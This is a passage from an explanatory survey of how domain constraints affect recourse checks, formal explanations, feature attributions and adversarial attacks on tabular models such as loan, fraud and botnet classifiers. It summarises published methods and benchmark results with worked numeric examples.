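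The other tool, DiCE, works with any model. For XGBoost on the same data, it suggested an action to 57.3% of refused applicants, but 42.1% got an impossible one and only about 15% got one they could take, although 77.7% had one available. DiCE also returned nothing for 21.1% of refused applicants who had recourse. That error is easier to notice than an impossible suggestion, but the lender can't tell from it whether the model or the search is at fault.

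### Sampling, and checking whole populations

No program can list every reachable record when a field is continuous. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) draw random records from the reachable set and estimate the share the model approves. A single approval proves that recourse exists. If the model rejects all 299 samples, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that the model approves fewer than 1% of reachable records. Recourse may still exist, for example if approval requires ten particular yes/no changes together, so that only one of the 1,024 combinations succeeds.

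The same estimate can identify the rule that blocks an applicant. Cheon and colleagues relax one rule at a time and measure how much the approved share rises. For (1, 0, 0), the model approves none of the four reachable records. If a, the permanent default flag, could change, the model would approve three of eight, so that flag is the obstacle. Advice about savings would not help the applicant, but the lender could let old defaults expire.

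Checking recourse only for current applicants can miss future applicants who have none. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for regions in which nobody has recourse, though it works only for linear models. In the example, every record with a = 1 belongs to such a region, but an audit of current applicants would miss it if none of them had defaulted. The method needs the model and a description of the population, such as a range for each field, so outsiders can audit a published scoring system without its private data. The paper cites a UK model for allocating livers that ruled out transplants for young patients, however ill they were.

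A check of whether everyone in a region has recourse depends on which people and actions it includes. Including people who can't exist may raise false alarms, but a result that everyone has recourse still holds for all the real people. If the check includes impossible actions, that result may be wrong. An analyst who is unsure of the rules should therefore define the population broadly and the possible actions narrowly. In bot detection, the analyst should instead define the actions broadly, because recourse there means that a bot can evade the filter.

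### Explanations that guarantee a decision

People may also want to know why a model made its current decision. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) criticises common explanation tools for lacking rigour, and gives the example of an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one. An abductive explanation cannot fit both, because it is a set of values from the record that fixes the model's prediction whatever values the other fields take. None of the values in the set can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

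For a record v with prediction c, a set of fields X is sufficient if:

for every input x, if x matches v on the fields in X, then the model predicts c

A solver can check whether a set of fields X is enough to explain a model's prediction for an input v by searching for another input that matches v on X but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists, X is enough. Domain rules limit the search to inputs that could occur, so fewer fields may be enough.

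The model above approves the applicant (0, 1, 0). Without domain rules, the only abductive explanation is "no past default and a guarantor". If the lender accepts guarantors only for people who have never defaulted, a and b can't both be 1, and "has a guarantor" is enough. The rule excludes two of the four records with b = 1, and the model approves the other two.

| (a, b, c) | Valid? | b + c − 2a | Decision |
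|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | Yes | 1 | Approve |
| (0, 1, 1) | Yes | 2 | Approve |
| (1, 1, 0) | No | −1 | Refuse |
| (1, 1, 1) | No | 0 | Refuse |

If an analyst leaves out a correct rule, the explanation may be longer than necessary, but it still guarantees the prediction. A false rule can make the explanation too short, so that a real record might match it and get a different decision.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much rules shorten explanations. They mined if–then rules that had no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the person is married", and explained predictions with and without these rules on 62 versions of 24 public datasets. They also computed contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of fields whose values must change for the prediction to change.

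The table gives average sizes, in fields, of the smallest explanations for decision lists, which are models made of ordered if–then rules.

| Dataset | Abductive, no rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

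Abductive explanations also became shorter for boosted trees and for neural networks with binary weights. On the Adult dataset, the network's average explanation shrank from 7.51 fields to 3.00.

Contrastive explanations had to change more fields when domain rules were enforced, because the rules forbid some of the simplest changes. Without rules, changing one field was always enough to change a decision list's prediction on the Adult dataset. But if a husband's marital status changes to "never married", the relationship field can no longer be "husband", so it has to change too. Denial constraints can restrict counterfactual explanations in the same way.

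Yu and colleagues also tested three popular tools that explain predictions but don't guarantee that the explanations are correct. LIME makes many altered copies of a record, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the fields, and Anchor searches for a short if-then rule. Yu and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it met the formal definition. For decision lists, applying the feature constraints raised the share of correct explanations from 6% to 31% for LIME, from 49% to 92% for SHAP and from 24% to 74% for Anchor. Many of the inputs that had refuted these explanations violated a constraint, so they no longer counted.

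The higher scores are reliable only to the extent that the rules are correct. On average, each rule was more than 99% accurate on test data, but there were nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, even with a limit on their length. If different records break different rules, the full set could exclude many real people. Yu and colleagues partly address this by removing rules one at a time to find those an explanation depends on. A user can then inspect a handful of rules and reject the explanation if one of them is false.

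### Redundant explanations

Domain rules can also produce explanations that are correct but misleading. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use the rule that only women can be pregnant. Suppose a model decides by sex alone and accepts every woman. For a pregnant woman, "she is a woman" and "she is pregnant" are both abductive explanations, because every valid record marked pregnant belongs to a woman. Someone investigating discrimination could wrongly conclude that the model uses the pregnancy field.

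The number of such explanations can grow exponentially with the number of fields. In another of their examples, a model reads only the last of n yes/no fields, and a rule makes that field 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the other fields are 1. With 21 fields, knowing that any ten of the other 20 are 1 is enough to determine the last. A record of all ones therefore has one explanation that mentions the field the model uses and 184,756 that don't.

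Cooper and Amgoud remove redundant explanations by comparing coverage, the set of valid records that an explanation applies to. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same records and more. For example, "she is a woman" replaces "she is pregnant" because it covers all women, pregnant or not. If two explanations cover exactly the same records, they keep only one.

This makes the computation harder. Checking that a set of values guarantees a prediction is co-NP-complete, so one counterexample refutes the guarantee, and a SAT solver can search for one. Checking that no other explanation has wider coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. The program has to consider every rival explanation, and rejecting a rival may require its own search for a counterexample.

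Checking only the records in a dataset takes less computation. The work grows polynomially with the numbers of records and fields, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works. But the dataset is too narrow as an encoded domain, so the explanations may fail on valid records outside it and can even contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a dataset in which a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations imply opposite classes for it.

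### Attributions in intrusion detection

LIME and SHAP score how much each field contributed to a prediction. They compute these scores, called feature attributions, by running the model on artificial records, which can break domain rules even when the original record is real. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that detect network attacks. For example, an altered traffic record might list UDP as its protocol but have flags that exist only in TCP, or it might have an average packet length above the maximum.

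If two models agree on every valid input and an explanation tool uses only the models' answers on valid inputs, it gives both models the same explanation. If the tool also uses their answers on invalid inputs, the explanations can differ even though the models agree on every real record. Researchers have built models that detect the artificial inputs of LIME and SHAP and give misleading answers to them.

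Tools that use gradients can give different results for two models that agree on every valid input. Suppose all loans have the same rate and term, so that the amount fixes the instalment. One model uses only the amount, and another uses only the instalment, scaled to give the same score on every valid loan. A gradient attributes the score entirely to the amount in the first model and to the instalment in the second. This is because a gradient measures the effect of changing one field alone, which would break the instalment formula.

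El-Mahmoud and colleagues define two measures: the chance that a run includes at least one invalid input, and the share of its inputs that are invalid. They measured neither, so we don't know how many inputs in the audit broke protocol rules. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports rates for LIME on six fields of the Adult census data. Of the altered records, 0.211% broke the physical rules tested, and 4.542% fell outside the dataset's limits on age and working hours, though such records aren't necessarily impossible. Drawing values from real records instead caused no violations of the physical rules. Even the smaller rate would put about ten impossible records in a run of 5,000, so nearly every run would include at least one. Network data have more links between fields, so their rate could be much higher.

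The audit used four traffic datasets to compare standard versions of four attribution tools with versions adapted to protocol rules. The adapted LIME samples a protocol, picks category values from training records with that protocol, adds noise to the numeric values, and then corrects any values that break the rules before running the model.

One test repeated each LIME explanation and measured the overlap between the top-ranked fields, where 1 means identical lists. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, in which adapting LIME reduced the overlap from 1.0 to an average of 0.575. In the other six, it raised the average from 0.31 to 0.58. The adapted version was therefore more consistent across datasets, but not always less repeatable.

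In a second test, the researchers replaced LIME's highly ranked fields with average values and checked whether the model's score changed. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four for a neural network, whose average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07. This doesn't establish that the adapted explanations are worse, because replacing fields with averages can itself create invalid records, such as one with a protocol flag of 0.3.

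The adapted tools also agreed more with one another about which fields mattered than the standard versions did, with an average rank correlation of 0.366 compared with 0.217. Part of this gain may come from two adapted tools that compare each record with the same kind of reference record, which makes similar answers more likely whether or not the rules have any effect.

The adapted LIME draws records differently and also repairs those that break the rules, so the audit can't separate the effects of these two changes. Adding only the repair step to the standard sampler would show how much the rules themselves change the attributions.

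## How attack algorithms search for valid counterexamples

An adversarial attack starts from one real record and alters it step by step, looking for a version that the model gets wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, relies on the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each field increases. PGD moves every field by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes the record too far from the original, PGD moves it back within the permitted distance. One step is

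x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α · sign(gradient))

where x(t) is the record after t steps, "sign" turns each field's gradient into +1, −1 or 0, and Π is the move back, known as projection.

The formula contains no domain rules, so a single step can make a record invalid. For the loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, suppose α is 0.1, numeric fields are measured in standard deviations, and one-hot entries are not scaled. If the standard deviation is 10,000 for amounts and 5 for open accounts, one step can raise the amount to 11,000 and the number of open accounts from 6 to 6.5. It can also change the term entries from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) and make the applicant a year older.

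### Freezing, choosing and recomputing fields

Fields that must not change are the easiest to protect. *FraudBench* multiplies each step by a mask that is 1 for every field the attacker can alter and 0 for every other field, so the attack never directly alters a field that must not change. In its loan data, borrowers can alter self-reported fields such as the amount, income and purpose, but not credit-bureau records. If a field can change but cannot decrease, such as a number of connections, the attack has to raise any lower value back to the original.

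After each step, *FraudBench* sets the largest entry in a one-hot field to 1 and the others to 0. This always produces a real category, but it can undo every attempt to change the category. Because *FraudBench* also limits the change in each entry to 0.1, a field that starts at (1, 0) can move only as far as (0.9, 0.1) before it is reset to (1, 0). The category therefore never changes, and the attack can succeed only through the numeric fields. Whole-number fields have a similar problem, since rounding after every step erases a change of 0.3 accounts.

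TabPGD, the gradient attack of Ben-Tov and colleagues, avoids this by keeping a running total of each entry's gradient and choosing the category with the highest total. If the gradients for 36 and 60 months are 0.1 and 0.4 in the first step and 0.5 and 0.3 in the second, the totals after the second step are 0.6 and 0.7, so the attack chooses 60 months after each step. The chosen category is always valid, but it may not help the attack, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and switching categories is a large one. For example, in the small network that computes min(z1, z2) − 0.2, raising z2 slightly from (1, 0) increases the score, but switching completely to (0, 1) leaves it at −0.2.

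Recomputation updates fields that other fields determine. Suppose the mask freezes the instalment because the lender calculates it. After the step that raises the amount to 11,000, the instalment is still 332.14, but the formula gives 11,000 × 0.03321431 = 365.36. *FraudBench* replaces the old value with the recomputed one after every step. The mask blocks only the attacker's own changes, so the instalment can still change with the amount, as it would at a real lender.

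*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extends this to any rule that sets a field equal to an expression. The method does not work for a rule such as open ≤ total, which can be satisfied in more than one way. If a record has 16 open accounts but a total of 14, the program could lower the first number or raise the second.

Recomputation can also conflict with the limit on change. Suppose the instalment may move by at most 20. If the attack recomputes the instalment and then projects it back within the limit, it ends at 352.14 and violates the formula. If the attack projects first and then recomputes, as *FraudBench* does, the instalment ends at 365.36 and exceeds the limit. Increasing the amount by about 600 would satisfy both the formula and the limit. An attack therefore has to check the rules and the limit together on the final record.

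### Turning rules into penalties

For rules that don't specify which field to correct, an attack can use the penalties that Simonetto and colleagues derive from their grammar. A penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and positive if it doesn't.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | 16 open accounts out of 14 give 2 |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number | An amount of 0 gives τ if amounts must be positive |
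| a = b | The difference between a and b, ignoring its sign | An instalment of 332.14 instead of 365.36 gives 33.22 |
| a is one of several values | The distance from a to the nearest value | 0.9 gives 0.1 if the entry must be 0 or 1 |
| Rule 1 ∧ rule 2 | The sum of the two penalties | |
| Rule 1 ∨ rule 2 | The smaller of the two penalties | |

The full instalment rule has one branch for each term, joined by "or". With an amount of 11,000 and the old instalment, the 36-month branch has a penalty of 33.22. In the 60-month branch, the term entry is wrong by 1 and the instalment is 87.45 above the correct 244.69, so the penalty is 88.45. The rule's penalty is the smaller of the two, 33.22.

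The attack adds up the penalties for all the rules, so the total depends on the units. An instalment error of 33.22 dollars adds more to the total than two surplus accounts do, and the same error in cents would add 3,322.

An impossible record can have a small penalty. Under the phishing rule (http ≤ 0) ∨ (slashes > 0), an address with three "http"s and no slash is impossible, but its total penalty is only τ, the smaller of 3 from the first branch and τ from the second. A program that allows small penalties to account for rounding might accept this address.

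### Gradient attacks with penalties

C-PGD, the first of two attacks in the 2021 framework, subtracts the penalties from the quantity that PGD maximises. It looks for a change δ, no larger than ε, with the highest value of

loss(x + δ) − total penalty(x + δ)

For the record with an amount of 11,000 and an instalment of 332.14, the penalty falls if the instalment rises or the amount falls, so following its gradient moves the record back towards consistency. But C-PGD doesn't guarantee a valid result, because the total still improves if a change raises the loss by more than it raises the penalty. Fixed steps also tend to miss equalities. If the instalment changes by 10 at a time, it goes from 362.14 to 372.14 and back without ever reaching 365.36.

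C-PGD uses the gradient only for convex penalties, where the search can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. A repair function handles the remaining rules, including many that contain "or". Large rule sets are also difficult because their penalties can push the same field in opposite directions. Simonetto and colleagues blame this conflict for C-PGD's failure on the botnet data, which have 360 rules.

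The 2024 paper identifies the step size as another likely weakness, because it shrinks on a fixed schedule whether or not the search is making progress. The first step is a tenth of ε, and in the ten-step runs that the paper uses for its comparisons, each later step is a tenth of the one before. Together, the ten steps add up to only about 11% of ε, so much of the permitted region is out of reach.

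The paper's replacement, CAPGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the objective, or if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. Each step carries over part of the previous one, which helps the search keep going in a productive direction. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid records.

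CAPGD also recomputes fields after every step, whereas C-PGD used penalties for many of the same rules. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the recomputation, the attack became weaker only on the Lending Club dataset, which has the instalment formula. The recomputation enforces equalities, but CAPGD still handles inequalities with penalties, so its output may violate them.

### Evolutionary search

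MoEvA2, the other attack in the 2021 framework, uses only the model's output probabilities and needs no gradients, so it also works on random forests. For a model that gives the probability of default, the attack tries to minimise three numbers at once, and a candidate succeeds if it meets all three conditions.

| Number to minimise | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| The model's probability of default | Below the threshold for refusal |
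| The distance from the original record | At most ε |
| The total penalty | Exactly 0 |

The search begins with many copies of the original record, because that record already satisfies the rules. Random starting records worked less well in early trials. The program then combines pairs of records, taking some fields from each, and randomly alters fields that the attacker may change, while respecting ranges and other single-field rules. It selects records for the next generation and repeats these steps.

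A record doesn't have to be valid yet at the selection step. The made-up candidates below are altered versions of a loan application. The model rejects an application if the predicted probability of default is at least 0.5.

| Candidate | Probability of default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.08 | 33.22 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.07 | 4 |

Candidate B is better than C on all three numbers, so the program discards C first. Neither A nor B is better than the other on all three, so the program can keep both, even though A breaks a rule and the model still rejects B. Combining the two later might produce a valid candidate that the model approves.

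Combining records can also break a rule that both parents satisfy. If one parent has an amount of 11,000 and an instalment of 365.36, and the other is the original application, a child could inherit the amount from the first and the instalment from the second. Its penalty would then be 33.22. Results must have a final penalty of zero, which excludes such records.

Evolutionary search is slow because the model has to score thousands of candidates for each record. CAA, the combined attack in the 2024 paper, therefore runs CAPGD first and uses evolutionary search only on the records where CAPGD failed. After each stage, it checks that the altered record obeys every rule, that the model's answer is wrong and that the distance is at most ε. These checks ensure that every success CAA reports is valid under the rules it was given, which neither its gradient steps nor its random alterations guarantee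 on their own.

### Projecting onto the rules with a solver

A solver can repair an invalid record after the attack. Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD, then used the optimisation program Gurobi to look for a valid record near the result. Either no valid record existed within the perturbation budget, or the solver found one and the model classified it correctly. The solver's query didn't include the model, so it didn't require the repaired record to be misclassified.

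The loan record shows how a repair can undo an attack. Suppose the attack raises the amount from about 10,000 to 11,000 but leaves the instalment at 332.14, and a solver may change one of the two values to make the record valid. If it changes the instalment to 365.36, the attack's change remains. If it changes the amount, the amount returns to about 10,000, its value before the attack.

CaFA, the system of Ben-Tov and colleagues, also uses a solver, but takes more care to preserve the attack. It works in three stages.

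1. It mines denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that must never hold together, from the training data.
2. It alters the record with TabPGD until the model gives the wrong answer.
3. If the altered record breaks a mined rule, the SMT solver Z3 looks for a nearby record that obeys all of them.

TabPGD scales each step to the field's range, so a field that runs from 0 to 40,000 changes more than one that runs from 0 to 50. After every step, it rounds integer fields to whole numbers, chooses one category in each one-hot field, and clips values that fall outside the field's range or the perturbation budget. Its output therefore satisfies the structural rules but may break relational ones.

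An optional extension, CWL0, reduces the number of altered fields. After a successful run, it gives each field the score

gradient × change / range

which estimates how much the field's alteration contributed to the attack. It freezes the field with the lowest score and runs TabPGD again, repeating this until the attack stops working or reaches a limit of 30 rounds. The original record usually obeys the mined rules, so changing fewer fields leaves fewer rules to repair.

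In the third stage, CaFA lets the Z3 solver change as few fields as possible. It starts with the fields that the rules restrict least and uses a binary search to find how many the solver must be allowed to change, up to half of them. The solver's formula also contains the structural rules and limits on the size of the repair. If Z3 finds a solution, the repaired record satisfies everything in the formula. The model may still classify the record correctly, so CaFA has to run the model again. Satisfying the formula also doesn't guarantee that the record obeys any rules CaFA failed to mine.

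### Why one distance over mixed units means little

An attack's budget limits how much the attack may alter a record. For a loan record, a single distance has to combine dollars, years, accounts and categories. Without rescaling, raising the loan amount by $1,000 counts as a change 100 times as large as making the applicant ten years older.

Rescaling removes the units, but it also makes the budget depend on the spread of the data. If the number of open accounts has a standard deviation of 5, one extra account is a change of 0.2, so a limit of 0.1 per field allows no whole-number change. If the attack divides by the range instead, one applicant with 500 accounts makes ordinary changes in that field look small. A budget can also rule out every change of category, because switching from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a move of about 1.41 in Euclidean distance, which exceeds a budget of 0.5.

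CaFA measures changes to an input by the largest change to any field, as a share of that field's range, and by the number of fields altered. These measures are easier to interpret than a single distance, but they still treat a change in income as equivalent to a change in email address if each counts as one field. *FraudBench* describes its budget as a stress test, not a model of what an attack requires.

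Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace distance with the cost to the attacker. The total is a sum over the fields:

cost(x, x′) = c1(x1, x1′) + c2(x2, x2′) + … + cn(xn, xn′)

Each term can have its own form. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, and the cost of switching categories can depend on both the old and the new category. All the terms are in the same unit, usually money, so they can be added.

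An attacker may also want a profit of at least τ, in which case they can spend up to g − τ on an attack that gains g if it succeeds. With τ = 100, the attacker can spend up to 400 on a record worth 500 and up to 4,900 on one worth 5,000. A single budget of 1,000 for both would overstate the threat to the first record and understate the threat to the second.

The tester has to estimate these costs. If the estimate is too low, the test treats more alterations as affordable, so a proof of robustness still holds at the real costs. An estimate that is too high can leave out attacks that people can afford.

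### Searching by cost

Kireev and colleagues treat the search as a walk through a graph. Each point is a valid record, and a line joins two records if they differ in exactly one field. Their main algorithm repeatedly takes the step that raises the model's score the most per unit of cost. It needs only the model's scores, and it never visits an invalid record if the valid records are described correctly.

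Changing one field at a time can miss valid inputs when rules link fields. No line in the graph joins the 10,000 loan to the 11,000 one, because the amount and the instalment have to change together, so the search would never find the larger loan even though it is valid. Kireev and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by choosing fields that don't depend on one another. A tester with linked fields could instead leave the instalment out of the graph and calculate it from the amount before running the model.

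Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered records, needs a faster method. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) presents Cat-PGD, which lets each one-hot field hold a mixture of categories during the search, with non-negative entries that sum to 1. After a gradient step, the algorithm alternates between projecting onto these mixtures and projecting onto the records within the cost budget, until the result satisfies both conditions.

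A partial switch costs a proportional amount. If switching to a category costs 20, a budget of 10 allows a record that is half in that category, although no real record in that category is within the budget. These partial records may make training stricter than necessary, but they aren't genuine counterexamples. Kireev and colleagues measure robustness after training with the graph search, which returns real categories.

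### Cost and validity are separate questions

Tightening the perturbation budget doesn't enforce the domain rules. A small change, such as raising the amount from 10,000 to 10,001 without changing the instalment, can be invalid, while the record with an amount of 11,000 and an instalment of 365.36 is valid despite being much further from the original.

Cat-PGD's cost tables rule out impossible switches between two values of one field by giving them an infinite cost. Each table covers a single field, so it can't exclude invalid combinations across fields, such as 16 open accounts when the total is 14.

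A record can be valid even if a particular attacker could not produce it. *FraudBench* tests for this separately by running its attacks first with only the validity rules, then with the mask that limits what the attacker can change. If an attack succeeds only without the mask, the model fails on valid records, but an attacker with the assumed powers could not produce the records the attack found.

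### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a longer search might succeed. In the 2024 experiments, one network for detecting botnet traffic kept 94% accuracy under CAA when the evolutionary search ran for 100 generations. With the same network and permitted changes, accuracy fell to 24% at 200 generations and to zero at 1,000.

Some results show directly that attacks miss valid counterexamples. For one Lending Club network, accuracy under attack rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when Simonetto and colleagues increased the permitted distance from 1 to 5. Every record within distance 1 is also within distance 5, so a perfect attack could not have raised the accuracy, and the wider search must have failed on some records where the narrower one had succeeded.

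CAPGD can discard a valid counterexample it has already found, because the published version returns the record with the highest value of loss minus penalty. For example, a valid record with a loss of 2 and no penalty has a value of 2, while an invalid record with a loss of 5 and a penalty of 1 has a value of 4. CAPGD returns the invalid record, and CAA's check then rejects it. Saving every valid counterexample found during the run would fix this.

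Running an ordinary attack and discarding the invalid results has a similar weakness. If few records remain, the model may be robust, or the attack may be bad at producing valid records. *FraudBench* therefore argues for building the rules into the search.

One version of the graph search examines a limited set of records in order of cost. Given enough time and memory, it finds the lowest-cost successful example in that set or shows that there is none. The faster greedy version usually came close to the minimum cost. Its median cost was the same as the minimum and its average was 1.8 times as high, but in a few cases its cost was more than 100 times the minimum, so it could miss an example within the attacker's cost limit.

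Even the complete version searches only the values on its grid. If the grid contains loan amounts in steps of 1,000, the search can't find an example at 10,400. If the search finds nothing, this proves that no example exists on the grid within the budget, but this encoded domain is narrower than the valid one.

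## Attack experiments with and without constraints

An attack that ignores domain constraints can change a model's answer on every record without producing a single valid record. Whether the model is fragile or safe then depends on whether a better attack could succeed within the constraints. Running attacks with and without constraints helps distinguish fragile models from safe ones, but many of these experiments measure the quality of the attack as much as the robustness of the model.

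### Early results

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) attacked models that detect phishing pages and network intrusions. They learned constraints from the data, then ran PGD, the standard gradient attack. Up to 82% of the altered records broke at least one constraint. A solver then tried to repair each invalid record by changing at most a fifth of its fields. Enforcing the constraints this way raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%, with the largest gain on the phishing data. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints make models more robust.

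Much of that gain may come from counting each failed repair as a correct answer by the model. The solver failed to repair about 40% of PGD's phishing records. Counting these as correct is reasonable if a deployed system rejects invalid records on arrival. But a failed repair shows only that the solver, which could change two of the ten fields, found no valid version. Their other attack alters one field at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

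In the same year, Simonetto and colleagues attacked one neural network that screens Lending Club loans and another that detects botnet traffic. They started from 4,000 loans that the first should reject and 389 botnet records that the second should flag. The last column of the table is the feasible success rate, the share of attacked records for which at least one altered version both changes the model's answer and satisfies every constraint.

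| Data | Attack | Changed the answer | Satisfied the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 0% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD (rules as penalties) | 22.03% | 61.68% | 9.85% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 (evolutionary search) | 99.90% | 100% | 97.48% |
| Botnet | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | PGD, then solver | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 17.57% | 0% | 0% |
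| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the botnet data, PGD changed the model's classification of every record, but all the altered records violated the constraints. Adding a solver to PGD made every record valid, but the model then classified them all correctly. In all 389 cases, MoEvA2 found a valid record that the model misclassified. Running only the first two attacks would therefore have given the false impression that the constraints fully protected the model.

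The constraints don't explain PGD's poor result on the loans either. Even without them, PGD changed only 22.20% of the model's predictions. MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48% of the loans using only valid records, which PGD could also have used.

MoEvA2 was less successful against random forests, which combine many decision trees. It fooled them with valid records for 41.51% of the loans, 39.30% of the malware files, 31.89% of the phishing addresses and 5.41% of the botnet records. An older attack that did not account for the rules produced no successful valid records for the loans, malware or botnet traffic. It succeeded on 8.50% of the phishing addresses because 84% of its altered addresses happened to obey the rules.

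### What unconstrained attacks do to a record

He and colleagues found that DeepFool, an attack that moves a record just across the nearest boundary between two predicted classes, often changed fields they treat as immutable. In 6,513 attacks on a neural network trained on the Adult census data, it changed race 648 times, sex 345 times and marital status 1,096 times. Treating marital status as immutable is debatable, since people marry and divorce.

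PGD and its one-step version, FGSM, never changed any of these three fields, although no rule prevented this. This is probably because the budget let each one-hot entry move by at most 0.3. A change that large turns (1, 0) into (0.7, 0.3), where the original category still has the larger entry. A larger budget might have produced the same violations as DeepFool.

In the diabetes data, one woman's record had a glucose reading of 86 and a body mass index of 30.2, and the model predicted no diabetes.

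LowProFool, an attack designed for tables, raised the glucose reading to 199 and the body mass index to 67.1, and the model switched to predicting diabetes. He and colleagues cite a scale on which a glucose reading of 200 indicates diabetes, so a patient with those values may well have the disease, and the new prediction isn't clearly wrong. The C&W attack gives better evidence of an error because it changed the prediction for the same record with a glucose reading of 136, which is in the normal range, and a body mass index of 43.2.

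Adversarial tests assume that the correct answer stays the same when an input is altered. Domain constraints don't guarantee this. For example, a loan application altered to request a much smaller amount can satisfy every constraint and deserve approval, even if the original did not.

Evaluators must also choose how much an impossible record should count. In the network-traffic study by Silva and colleagues, where an attack produced impossible category values, the scoring tool keeps such records and gives each altered record a weight that falls with its distance from the original. Records within a threshold get full weight. The threshold is twice the number of categorical fields plus the sum of the median sizes of the numeric fields. Beyond it, each impossible category value adds a penalty to the distance.

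Suppose there are four categorical fields and the medians add up to 2, so the threshold is 10 and the penalty is 4. A record at distance 12 with one broken category is treated as if it were at distance 16, which gives it a weight of 0.46. A record at distance 8 with the same broken category keeps its full weight, because the penalty applies only beyond the threshold. The weight never reaches zero, so even an absurd record slightly lowers the model's measured robustness. A success rate that counted only feasible records would treat both examples as failed attacks. The tool also has versions of its attacks that keep only the largest entry in each category, which avoids the problem for one-hot fields.

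### Filtering afterwards or searching within the rules

*FraudBench* isolates the effect of constraints by running the same attack on the same model with the same budget under three protocols.

- **No constraints:** the attack ignores the rules, and every altered record counts.
- **Filtering:** the attack is the same, but only valid records count.
- **Constrained search:** the attack repairs the record after every step. A second version also applies a mutability mask, which freezes the fields that the attacker can't control.

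The benchmark uses four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the fields are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, links such as open ≤ total, valid categories |
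| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, ranges |

TabularBench, the earlier benchmark for constrained attacks, ranks deep-learning models. *FraudBench* adds decision trees and focuses on data in which fraud is rare. Its main attack, the gradient method CAPGD, takes ten steps against a small neural network and can change each field by up to 0.1 on the model's rescaled inputs. The results are averages over three runs.

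The scores below are PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks fraud above ordinary records. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of fraud in the data. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that approved every card payment in CCFD would be 99.83% accurate.

| Dataset | Unaltered records | No constraints | Filtering | Constrained search | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
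| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

The unconstrained attack ruined the ranking on three datasets, and the effect of adding constraints varied. On Sparkov, requiring valid categories alone restored most of the score. On IEEE-CIS, the score recovered only when the mask stopped the attacker from changing some fields. On Lending Club, none of the constraints helped. The score there was 0.105, about the lowest possible when a fifth of the loans default, so the attack had pushed almost every defaulter below almost every reliable borrower, with or without the constraints.

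The Sparkov result may overstate the model's robustness, because the repair step and the budget of 0.1 together prevent the attack from changing the purchase category. A fraudster who could change it might do more damage.

The filtering column gives a score of 0.433 for IEEE-CIS, although no altered record passed the filter, so there were none to score. Unaltered records have exactly the same score, so the benchmark apparently replaced the rejected records with the originals. *FraudBench* warns against reading these numbers as evidence of robustness.

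CCFD serves as a control because it has no rules to enforce, and filtering leaves its results unchanged, as expected. Its scores are very unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.262 under attack. The benchmark uses a tenth of each dataset and tests on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten fraudulent payments in the CCFD test set.

### What the mask removed

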